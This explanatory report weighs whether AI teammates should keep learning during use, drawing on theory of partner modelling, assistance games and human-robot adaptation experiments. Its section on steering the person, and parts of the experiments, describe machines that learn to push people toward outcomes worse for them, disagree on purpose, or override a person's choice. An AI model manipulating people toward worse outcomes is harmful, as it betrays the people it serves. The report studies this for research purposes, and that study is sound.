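# Should AI Teammates Keep Learning on the Job? What Theory, Experiments and Deployed Systems Show

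## What it means for an AI teammate to keep learning

An AI teammate is an AI system that shares a task with a person over repeated interactions, where what each does depends on what the other does. A coding agent that works for months in the same repository as one programmer fits this definition, as does a warehouse robot that hands parts to the same assembler every shift, but a translation program that someone opens once does not. Whether a machine should be called a "teammate" is disputed, and this definition does not settle the question. Stefik, in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2024), recounts that in 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass preferred to call a robot a tool if it could not behave as people expect a team member to.

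Online learning means changing a system's behavior based on experience it gathers while people are using it. A coding agent that learns this way is more useful because it can stop repeating last week's mistake. But the programmer using it is learning too. After a few weeks, she knows which jobs she can hand over unchecked and where the agent tends to make mistakes. Psychologists call this knowledge a mental model. When the agent changes, part of her mental model becomes outdated, and she may have no way of telling which part.

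### Frozen, retrained, or learning in use

Most current assistants run on a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the network's output becomes useful. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a program or a human grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Developers can release it, or go back to it if a later version performs poorly.

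A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Transformer's early 2026 explainer, *Teaching AI to learn*, points out that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change them. It argues that this is a good thing with current methods, because if every user reaction altered the model, malicious users could easily train it to be racist and well-meaning ones would probably erode its original training.

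Periodic retraining is the usual workaround. Engineers collect new data, decide what to keep, train and test a new checkpoint, and release it, so users get all the changes at once. Online learning removes the delay between an experience and the resulting change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes the two approaches by who controls the learning, regardless of the algorithm. In ordinary training, engineers choose the data and schedule the updates, while a self-evolving agent learns from its own interactions as they happen. The distinction is less clear in practice. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains on its users' reactions so often that the process looks much like online learning, although engineers still run it.

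### Learning the work and learning the person

Task learning covers the work and its environment. For example, an assistant that books travel might store, after two failed attempts, the fact that one airline's website rejects a booking unless the passport number is entered first. The assistant can also adjust its partner model, which is its estimate of what a particular person wants, knows, can do and usually does. After a month of bookings, it might start offering a traveler the late train ahead of the early flight because she keeps choosing it. Knowing how the website works would help the assistant book for any customer, but many of them would not want the late train.

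Real work mixes knowledge of the task with knowledge of the person. Stefik describes a toddler who sees his father struggling at a closet with his arms full of packages, runs over and opens the door. The child needs to know how doors work and to understand what his father is trying to do and why he can't do it. An assistant can also confuse the two kinds of knowledge. If the traveler takes cheap flights only because her employer won't pay for others, an assistant that records a taste for cheap flights has mistaken a fact about the task for a fact about the person.

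### Where the learning is stored

A lesson has to sit somewhere if it is to affect next month's booking.

Training can put a lesson into the network's weights. The lesson is then spread across many weights, and the network can apply it without looking anything up. But training on new material also tends to damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One workaround, low-rank adaptation, freezes the main network and trains a small set of extra weights on top. Transformer compares these to a sticky note in a cookbook and says that one set takes about as much memory as a short phone video, so keeping a separate set for each customer takes little storage. The method suits small changes but can't realistically teach the network a completely different subject.

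Agent memory is stored text, such as notes, rules and past cases, that a language model reads before it acts. The model's weights don't change. IBM's *ALTK Evolve* is a typical design. When an agent finishes a task, the software extracts general rules from the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and their results. It rates each rule by how often it applies, how much it matters and how confident the system can be in it, then discards the weak ones. At the start of the next task, it retrieves the rules that fit and adds them to the model's input. On AppWorld, a test built from multi-step software tasks, IBM reports a gain of 8.9 points in completed scenarios, and 14.2 points on the hardest tasks. These are IBM's figures for its own product, and they cover only task learning.

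The parameters of an explicit partner model are a much smaller thing: a handful of labeled numbers that stand for what the person wants or tends to do. Say the travel assistant starts out undecided, at 50 percent each, between a traveler who cares mostly about price and one who cares mostly about time. It assumes that a price-minded traveler picks the cheaper of two trips 80 percent of the time and a time-minded one 30 percent of the time. She picks the cheaper trip. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is price-minded becomes

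(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73,

and a second cheap choice takes it to about 0.88. The designer can display that number, and the traveler can ask for a reset to 0.5. The weakness is that the model can hold only what its designer made room for, and this one has no slot for the employer's travel policy.

| Where the learning sits | Speed | Reversal | Can the person inspect the change? | Does one user's experience affect others? |
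|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Slow; needs a training run | Restore an earlier checkpoint, which also throws out everything learned since | Hardly; only tests of behavior show it | Yes, if users share the model; no, if each has separate extra weights |
| Agent memory | Fast; often in time for the next task | Edit or delete the entry, once someone has found it | Yes, as text, though its effect on behavior can be unclear | Only if users share the memory |
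| Partner-model parameters | Fast; can follow each observation | Reset the numbers | Yes, if the designer displays them | Usually not |

Plain text helps with inspection only up to a point. In *Self-Improvement Is Release Engineering*, Floyd imagines waking up to a list of what an agent changed about itself overnight: a new skill for retrying failed steps, a reorganized memory, and a rewritten rule for which record to trust when two disagree. The owner can read every line and still not know which edit matters, or how to remove the new rule if it proves subtly wrong. Floyd thinks trust depends on whether a person can inspect and reverse such changes, and hardly at all on how intelligent the model is. This is a practitioner's judgment, and he gives no measurements to support it.

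For widely used assistants in late 2026, learning after release mostly means agent memory. An essay from late August by Pathways AI describes large databases of text files, from which software inserts pieces into the model's context, the text it reads when it answers. The results can be clumsy. For example, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, tends to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search. The essay mentions nightly weight updates for each user or company only as a future possibility. In July, Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, defended frozen weights by arguing that prompts, tool settings, stored knowledge and the order of work can all still be improved. In November, Annie Wang's *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (2026) likewise argued that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool.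 But *Beneath the Surface* (2026), by Xiaobo Wang, Zimu Wang, Ye and colleagues, examined improvements to the software around a model and found them costly, unreliable and inconsistent in how they transferred.

### Two parts of predictability

Predictability is how well a person can forecast what the machine will do and where it will make mistakes. It depends on legibility and stability. Legibility is how easily the person can understand the rule behind the machine's current behavior, and stability is how consistently the machine responds to the same input over time. People often confuse the two, but a system can have either one without the other.

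An accountant might use a program to pick out expense claims to check by hand. One version flags every claim above a limit, which it resets each night to suit the office's workload. This version is legible, because anyone can understand its rule in a sentence, but it is unstable, because a $400 claim that passed on Monday may be flagged on Tuesday. Another version is a frozen neural network. It is stable, since it gives the same claim the same verdict year after year, but illegible, since nobody can say what the flagged claims have in common.

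The accountant only needs to see tonight's number to keep up with the moving limit. Learning what verdicts to expect from the frozen network takes her months of working through cases, but what she learns stays useful. If a program relearned its rule every night and she couldn't understand the rule, neither approach would work.

Frozen weights don't guarantee stability, either. Salesforce AI Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests what happens when a language model stays the same but the "harness" around it grows. The harness consists of the tools, written skills and specialist agents that the main agent can call on. The benchmark adds to it in stages, over 17 sequences and 802 tasks, and checks whether the agent can still do what it did before. Often it can't. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7 percent after specialist agents were added. This happened in a setting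 where the agent carried no experience forward, so its own learning can't have been the cause. A person working with such an agent would see it fail at tasks it used to handle, even though the model was the same.

### The argument for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that present models get good at tasks a computer can replay thousands of times and score automatically. Nobody can replay a court case or an election campaign that way, and the outcome takes months to arrive. The information a system would need for such work, including what mistakes it makes there, comes out only in use. Patel compares present models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a lab's computing power goes into serving users, and that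 hardly any of that work improves the model.

Patel doubts that a written summary can preserve what a model learns while working. In an earlier example, which the blog New Savanna (2025) quoted, he edits an essay with a model. He rewrites a bad paragraph himself, shows the model what he did, and finds its suggestions for the next paragraph much improved, but the model loses that grasp of his style by the end of the session. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he compared relying on notes to having a beginner try to play the saxophone, fail, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another beginner who has never touched the instrument. Pathways AI makes a related point from research on experts, who can't put most of their tacit knowledge into words even in structured interviews. Morris, in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is* (2025), also wants the learning stored in the weights,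 as do the founders of the startup Engram in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, though the founders have a commercial interest.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the main reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Models already adapt to the text in their context, and he described this in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of what people do on the job. A million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought in-context learning and broad training beforehand might together be enough, and he called longer contexts an engineering problem. If a day's work produces roughly 30,000 tokens of relevant text, a million-token context fills up in 33 working days, and six months of work would need close to four million tokens. Amodei also acknowledged that performance may degrade when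 a company serves a model at longer contexts than the model was trained on.

Amodei observed that engineers rarely complain that a coding agent doesn't know their codebase, because it can read at once what a new hire would spend months absorbing. Patel answered that a codebase is a written record of the work, and that few other jobs have one. So the disagreement is largely about how much of a job is written down, which varies by job. Long context looks least promising when the model has to learn about a person. Patel's video editors, for example, spend months learning his tastes. Amodei replied reasonably that a model could study the history of edits and ask questions, but he was describing systems he expected within a few years. He was hardly arguing against learning on the job, since he also expected Anthropic or someone else to solve it for a single model within a year or two.

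Patel also objects that a store of context that grows with every lesson can't scale, whereas human learning compresses experience and generalizes better as a result. That may be right about capability, but once a lesson is compressed into weights, someone working with the system can no longer read or delete it as she could a note, and she can discover the change only when it shows up in the system's behavior.

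### The argument for caution

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) is the classic statement of what a person needs from an automated teammate. Drawing on how people coordinate, it argues that in closely interdependent work, a person can plan her own actions only if she can accurately predict what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience together, including small private signals and habits. Bureaucracies with high turnover lack that experience and make up for it with written procedures.

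From this they derived a requirement of mutual predictability, meaning that a machine teammate must be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict the people around it. It should act "neither capriciously nor unobservably", which comes close to requiring stability and legibility separately. They therefore warned that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. The more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's style, the more reluctant the operator may become to adjust her own habits, because the machine's changes confuse her. The team could then gain from the machine's adaptation but lose some of the operator's.

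The requirement is also a reason for an AI teammate to keep learning. A machine can't predict a particular person without some model of her, and the paper explicitly says the agent should be able to tell whether its partner is having trouble and how she has adapted when a plan failed. An agent that couldn't update its model of her would struggle to do that for long.

The evidence for the warning is thin. Klein and colleagues wrote "might", and they reported no experiment in which a machine's learning harmed a team. The National Academies' 2014 report *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* repeats the point almost word for word and cites them for it, so it adds authority but no new data. The best-documented trouble in the 2004 paper comes from airliners, whose flight management systems left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The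 paper attributes this confusion to automation that failed to make its state and intentions obvious, a problem that holding a system's behavior constant would not fix.

The remedies that Klein and colleagues proposed allow an agent to keep changing. They wanted agents to make their changes obvious, much as a driver rushing someone to the hospital switches on the hazard lights to warn others that the usual expectations no longer hold. They also proposed explicit policies that limit what an agent may do, which people can set and alter while the system runs. The agent becomes more predictable in the areas that a policy covers, and the people who work with it can decide where they need that most.

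## Theory of how a machine learns its partner while working

Most theories of how a machine can learn about its partner on the job build on the calculation in the travel assistant example, which, after two cheap bookings, gave an 88 percent probability that the user cared mostly about price. Researchers call the probabilities the machine assigns to the person's possible goals its belief.

### Inferring a goal from behavior

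The calculation needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. If the designer assumed that people always take the best action, one slip by the traveler would rule out her true goal for good. The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Its standard form is

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(λ × value of the action under that goal),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and λ sets how reliable the person is. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows she almost always picks the best option.

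*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tested how reliable a robot should assume its teacher to be. A simulated teacher guided the robot around a grid, and the robot inferred from the route which places were valuable. The robot did best when λ, the reliability it assumed, was moderate. When λ was too low, the robot treated the route as noise and learned nothing from it. When λ was too high, the robot predicted the same perfect route for many different sets of values, so the teacher could not show it which set was hers.

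### When the goal changes

The traveler may want a low price (goal A) or a short trip (goal B). With the same probabilities as before, each cheap booking multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.8/0.3, and three of them raise the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.95. Then her circumstances change and she starts to want short trips. The faster trip has probability 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B, so each fast booking multiplies the odds in favor of A by 0.2/0.7.

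An assistant can also allow for such a change. If its designer assumes a 10 percent chance that she switches goals between bookings, the assistant replaces its belief p with 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) before each new observation. This pulls the belief back toward 0.5. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule as before.

| Her choice | Belief in A if goals never change | Belief in A with a 10% chance of a switch |
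|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheap | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cheap | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Cheap | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fast | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Fast | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Fast | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The assistant that assumes a fixed goal needs three fast bookings before it favors B, and the other needs two. That gap widens the longer they work together. After 30 cheap bookings, the fixed-goal assistant would need 24 fast ones to favor B, while the other would still need only two, because its belief in A cannot rise above about 0.94 however many cheap trips she books.

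The drawback appears when the traveler's goal hasn't changed. A traveler who wants low prices still books the faster trip one time in five. After three cheap bookings, one stray choice leaves the fixed-goal assistant's confidence that she wants low prices at 0.84, but drops that of the assistant that allows for changing goals to 0.57. Two strays in a row, which have a 4 percent chance on any given pair of bookings, make the second assistant rate the wrong goal as more likely. It would then start recommending expensive flights to someone who still wants cheap ones. Faster adaptation therefore makes the assistant less confident and less steady. The best setting depends on how often people change their minds, which the designer usually has to guess.

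### Assistance games

So far the traveler just books trips while the assistant watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model the person and the robot as players in one game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does, and on a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. Because the reward is shared, the robot benefits from learning θ, and everything the person does is evidence about it. This differs from copying the person's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself.

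Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the pair can play optimally even if the robot tracks only the current state and its belief about θ. They also treated θ as static, so their robot is like the assistant that assumes a fixed goal.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best choice therefore violates the robot's assumption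 that she is ignoring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate this assumption.

It is less clear whether ordinary users would manage to teach a robot optimally. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that optimal teachers have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and that simply doing the task well may be easier.

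Early work on assistance games used toy settings with around ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. A neural network uses the history of play to estimate which type of block belongs in each location and to predict the person's next move. A search procedure then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and picks the most promising action. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had to learn prediction and action together, and it learned to build almost nothing. They think this was because most of its early blocks were wrong and reduced its reward.

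Working with a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant placed about 27 percent of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate that expert. Several were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

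Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant beforehand against a fixed model of a human builder. During play, it learns only by improving its estimates of the house being built and the builder's next moves. Each participant built the same house five times in a row. The results show that goal inference can work at scale, but they can't show how well the assistant would work with someone whose habits change over months of working with it.

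### Partners the machine has never met

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how a machine can cooperate with a partner it has never trained with, when the two have arranged nothing in advance. Many researchers train a single policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, against a large population of simulated partners, hoping it will cope with any newcomer. Others give the machine a library of partner types, and it uses Bayes' rule to pick the one that fits its current partner. With either method, what the machine learns usually applies to a single task.

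In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) estimated what a partner is able to do, so that the machine could reuse its partner model across tasks. Their example is a household robot whose new partner leaves a bulky object for the robot to carry. She may have a plan in mind, or she may be unable to lift it, and the robot should divide up the next day's chores differently in each case.

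One method describes a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities. After each shared task, the program samples 500 candidate lists. For each candidate, it works out how the pair would have done the task if the partner had those capabilities, and keeps the candidate if the result resembles what happened. The share of kept candidates that include a capability becomes the estimated probability that the partner has it. The robot then plans the next task for both of them but carries out only its own part.

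In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the robot's estimates of what its partner could do were almost entirely right after five tasks. Early on, the simulated partner corrected about 75 percent of the robot's actions. By the end, that share had fallen below 30 percent for a partner with few limitations and below 5 percent for one with many. In a cooking game based on Overcooked, the program also learned roughly what simulated partners could do, and it assigned them fewer jobs they couldn't do. But corrections hardly fell for two of the three kinds of partner. There are many equally good ways to make a salad, so knowing that someone can chop doesn't reveal whether she plans to chop now.

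Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 225 rounds of the cooking game, with certain actions blocked to simulate missing abilities. The original method got between 46 and 75 percent of the capabilities wrong, because people rarely followed the one plan the program had computed. An extended version compared each candidate with many plausible ways of playing and cut the error to between 27 and 39 percent. This is a large improvement, but the result is still weak. Some players couldn't handle any of the three vegetables, so they lacked three of the ten listed capabilities. Assuming these players could do everything would have given an error of 30 percent, and the extended method's error was 29 percent.

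The paper reports that the method also adapts when a simulated partner's capabilities change. But the method's basic rule pools the kept candidates from every task with equal weight, so a change should be harder to detect after a long partnership, as it was after 30 cheap bookings in the traveler's case.

### Deciding whether to follow or lead

People also adapt to the machine, some more readily than others. The Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, from *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), represents this readiness with one number. In the paper's example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door, which works better because the robot's sensor can then see the exit, or so that the robot faces away, which the person may prefer. Each way of doing the job is a mode in the model. If the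 two push in different directions, the table doesn't move.

The person's adaptability, α, is the probability that she switches to the robot's mode at the next step, so she never switches at α = 0 and always switches at α = 1. "Bounded memory" means she considers only the last few steps, three in the main version. The robot can observe the table and infer both modes from recent moves. It can't observe α, so it keeps a probability for each of five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

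Suppose it starts with equal belief in all five, which makes her chance of switching 0.5 on average. If she insists on her own mode, each value gains weight in proportion to 1 − α, and the beliefs become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Her expected chance of switching falls to 0.25. If she gives way instead, it rises to 0.75. (The full model also allows for a small chance of a random action.)

The robot leads or follows depending on which has the higher expected reward, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose the better direction is worth 10, the other is worth 7, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Following now yields 7. Leading for one more step yields an expected 0.9 × (10p + 7(1 − p)), where p is her chance of switching, and this exceeds 7 only if p is above about 0.26. The robot therefore leads at the start, when p is 0.5, and follows after one refusal, when p is 0.25.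 If the better direction were worth much more, the robot would lead for longer.

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues point out in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* that the robot's belief about α, the partner's adaptability, can change only when the two disagree. A robot running this model may therefore disagree deliberately when a delay would do little harm, even if its partner is already doing the right thing. The partner would see it push the wrong way for no apparent reason.

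Later versions relax some of the assumptions. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), both the person's current mode and her adaptability are hidden from the robot, though α still stays fixed throughout the task. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the person learns, with some probability, the rewards of different responses to the robot's action, instead of copying the robot.

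### Two learners at once

Each of these methods assumes that something about the person stays fixed, whether her goal, her abilities or her readiness to adapt. Meanwhile, she is learning about the machine. The person and the machine each learn from the other's past behavior, so when one changes, what the other has learned becomes less accurate.

In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a model that assumed a person remembers only one step. In 23 percent of the samples, the robot and the person kept switching modes at the same time, each adopting the one the other had just left. When the person went back to her original mode, the robot interpreted this as accommodation, because it had just used that mode itself. A three-step memory let the robot detect that she was insisting on her mode, but longer memories also make the robot slower to respond to real changes in her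 behavior.

Fast learning on both sides can fail for the same reason that two people blocking each other's way can stay stuck when both keep moving. They get past when exactly one of them moves. If each moves with probability s, the chance of this on any attempt is 2s(1 − s). They need two attempts on average when s is 0.5 and more than five when s is 0.9, and they never get past if both always move. If one always moves and the other always stands still, they get past on the first attempt.

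Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied this problem in experiments with people. Each participant moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's action and on a hidden action by the machine, which the machine adjusted to lower a different quantity. In the first experiment, with 20 participants, the machine responded to each participant's movements at various speeds.

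When the machine adjusted slowly, the pair settled near a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither could do better by changing alone. When it adjusted quickly, it responded almost immediately to each of the person's movements, so the person could learn to choose actions that led to favorable responses. The pair then settled near a Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, and the person did better. The machine's aim and method were the same throughout, so the difference came from its learning speed alone.

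In simulations, *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) found a trade-off similar to the one in the booking example. A constant learning rate brought the human and AI policies together faster at first but could leave mild oscillations. A rate that shrank over time gave smoother paths, but the policies did not always fully converge.

These results show that two learners can reach a stable arrangement, but they don't guarantee it in general. Chasnov and colleagues used a task in which each side controlled one number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved optimality on the assumption that someone can program both players in advance, and left open how two independent players would reach compatible policies. Even when both players want the same thing, there may be several stable arrangements. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical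 Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that without some way to signal, neither player can know which one the other will choose.

### When the model of the person is wrong

All of this depends on the machine's assumptions about people. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside the possibilities it allows. More data doesn't fix this, and can make it worse. After ten bookings by the traveler whose employer pays only for cheap flights, the assistant will be more than 99.99 percent sure that she cares mostly about price. It will then recommend a slow, cheap route for a holiday she is paying for herself. The later discussion of deployed systems covers a real case, a learning thermostat that misread its users' intent.

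Laidlaw and colleagues tested the standard assumption that people act to maximize reward. They trained simulated builders to do this, then compared them with real players. After five minutes, one of these builders had finished 96 percent of a house, while people had finished 42 percent. It also predicted people's next actions very poorly.

One remedy is to learn the human model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, trained a program to imitate them, and combined that program with planning. The combined model finished 44 percent of its building task in five minutes and predicted people's actions far better. It covers only behavior like that in the recordings, though, and none of the five players had worked with the assistant for months.

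Some wrong assumptions also do little harm. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports simulations in which a person and a robot tried to prepare the right recipe. When the person taught the robot through her actions but sometimes made mistakes, they succeeded 97 percent of the time if the robot allowed for mistakes and 96 percent if it didn't. When she acted as if the robot weren't there and sometimes made mistakes, they succeeded only 48 percent of the time, even if the robot's model of her was right. In this small domain, her willingness to teach mattered more than the accuracy of the robot's assumptions.

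It would help most if the machine could detect when none of its hypotheses fit. Bayes' rule alone doesn't show this, because the probabilities add up to one even when every hypothesis fits badly. The method of Tisnikar and colleagues comes closer. With human players, the original version typically kept fewer than ten candidates per task, a sign that its model didn't describe how people play. A designer could have the machine stop and ask when so few candidates remain.

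### Steering the person

A machine that models how people adapt can use the model to change what they do. The robot in the table-carrying task is designed to do this, leading adaptable people toward the better direction. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues describe a robot that may teach its partner something by failing on purpose.

Chasnov and colleagues showed that a person can end up worse off when a machine learns while working with them. In another experiment with 20 people, the machine tried slightly different rules for responding to the participant, measured which gave it a better result, and adjusted its rule in that direction. Over repeated rounds, play shifted to the machine's best outcome, which was worse for the participant, even though she responded optimally to what she saw. The machine never estimated what she wanted. Banning explicit partner models would therefore not prevent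 machines from steering people, because a machine can learn to do so from its own results.

In an assistance game, the machine should have no reason to steer a person toward a worse outcome, because its payoff is the person's own reward, but this depends on the designer getting that reward right. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant only for its own actions, and warned that such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building. In the work on mutual adaptation, the robot maximizes a reward different from the person's, on the grounds that the robot may have information she lacks. If the designers are wrong about which direction is better, the method leads adaptable people to the worse one.

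The person also has more power to refuse when carrying the table than in the experiment by Chasnov and colleagues. Someone carrying the table can see which way the robot is pushing and hold her ground until it gives way. Participants in the experiment saw only the height of a bar, and the machine had no rule that made it yield.

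## Experiments with partners that adapt to people

Theory can't predict how people will react to a machine that adapts to them. Researchers have studied this mostly with robots and simple games, in short sessions where one person works with one machine. In these experiments, adaptation often made the pair work together more smoothly or kept the person's trust, but it didn't always produce the best result on the task.

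### Swapping jobs with a robot

People in teams sometimes cross-train, swapping jobs for a while to learn what each other's work involves. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried this with a robot and 36 participants from MIT. The person placed screws in three positions, and the robot drilled them. Some participants liked to place all the screws before any drilling, while others wanted each screw drilled before they placed the next. The researchers asked each participant for a preferred method, then started the robot on a clearly different one.

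The person and the robot trained in a virtual environment, alternating between two phases. In one, each did their own job, and the robot counted what the person did in each situation. These counts gave it a partner model, a set of probabilities for her next move. In the other phase, they swapped jobs. Whenever the person chose an action in the robot's role, the program raised the reward for that action in that situation. In her role, the robot drew its moves from the partner model, so she could see something of that model in how it placed the screws.

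The designer has to decide how much weight to give the robot's starting assumptions, which the program treats as imaginary observations. Suppose the robot starts with an even split between "she places the next screw" and "she waits for the drill", and then sees her wait three times. If the even split counts as ten observations, the probability that she waits rises to 8/13, or about 0.62. If it counts as two, it rises to 4/5, or 0.8. As with the travel assistant, a robot that adapts faster is also more easily misled by a few unusual choices.

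Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the person marked each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. In the actual task that followed, the cross-trained pairs had 71 percent more simultaneous motion (p = 0.02), and the person spent 41 percent less time idle (p = 0.04). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Participants also trusted the cross-trained robot more and thought it performed better (p < 0.01).

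The researchers also measured how well the two partners' expectations matched. After cross-training, more of the robot's planned actions matched what the participant thought it should do (p < 0.01). The robot was also less uncertain about the person's next move (p = 0.04). They measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two moves are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a 90 percent probability.

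These are large improvements, but the experiment compared two robots that learned from the person in different ways, so it can't show whether either beats a robot that stays the same. It also can't separate what the robot learned from what the person learned by doing the robot's job. Much of the benefit may have come from the person's learning.

### Learning a preference or challenging it

Cross-training teaches the robot what the person prefers, even if that preference is bad. This is a realistic concern because experiments in *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming* (2021) found that people's strategies in human-agent teams were varied and often suboptimal, though people could also adapt them.

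Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore tested whether a robot could lead people to a better method without losing their trust. Their experiment used the table-carrying task and the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, which estimates how readily someone will switch to the robot's way of working. The 69 participants clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table, rather than carrying a real one. If the robot chose the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, the table stayed still and they saw a message about the disagreement. The researchers started the table slightly turned toward the worse position so that it would look closer and more people would prefer it.

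The experiment compared three robots. One always turned the table in the better direction. Another cross-trained with the participant. The third used the adaptation model, so it led people who seemed willing to switch and followed those who didn't.

Participants were more likely to switch to the better direction with the robot that used the adaptation model than with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). They also found the robot with the adaptation model more trustworthy than the one that never gave way (p = 0.048), and rated its performance as a teammate no worse than the cross-trained robot's. Both p-values are only a little below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so this experiment alone is modest evidence. A 2017 journal article by Nikolaidis and colleagues likewise reports that teams did better than when only the robot adapted, and that people still trusted the robot.

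Everyone who worked with the robot that never gave way switched, because the table wouldn't move until they did. Their switching is therefore a poor test of whether the robot persuaded anyone.

### When the robot can ignore the person

A person carrying one end of a table can refuse to move, but someone steering a robot arm with a joystick has less power because the arm can ignore her. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* tested this situation with 51 participants, who used the arm to clear two bottles off a table. Each participant chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. This represented cases where, for example, the other bottle is heavier and should go into the bin first.

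A robot that maximized only the task score would always take the better bottle, whatever the person did with the joystick. The researchers therefore added a penalty for disagreement, so that the adaptive robot would take account of her. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other was worth 10. Each step in which the robot seemed to be heading for a different bottle from hers subtracted up to 0.32 points. Three steps at the full penalty subtracted 0.96 points, almost all of the better bottle's 1-point advantage, and a fourth brought the total penalty above that advantage. If the robot predicted that she would hold out for longer than that, it went for her bottle instead.

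Each participant worked with one of three robots and did the task three times.

| Robot | What it did | Which bottle it reached | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Always went for the better bottle | The better one every time | Lower than with mutual adaptation (p = 0.010) |
| Mutual adaptation | Led people who seemed willing to switch and followed the others | The better one for 9 of 16 people in the last trial, and for 12 of 16 at least once | 3.94 out of 5 |
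| One-way adaptation | Worked out which bottle the person wanted and helped her reach it | The worse one in all three trials for 15 of 17 people | No significant difference from mutual adaptation |

The differences in performance were large. Based on the test statistics, a randomly chosen participant from the no-adaptation group would outscore one from the mutual-adaptation group about 90 percent of the time, counting ties as half. A participant from the mutual-adaptation group would outscore one from the one-way group about 82 percent of the time. However, the values the researchers chose for the bottles limited the gap to at most one point in eleven.

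The type of robot also accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in trust ratings and 28 percent in ratings of how well the pair worked together, which psychologists would usually call large effects. The comparison between mutual and one-way adaptation is less certain because, with about 16 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 points or more on the five-point trust scale. Leading people toward the better bottle may therefore have reduced trust by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

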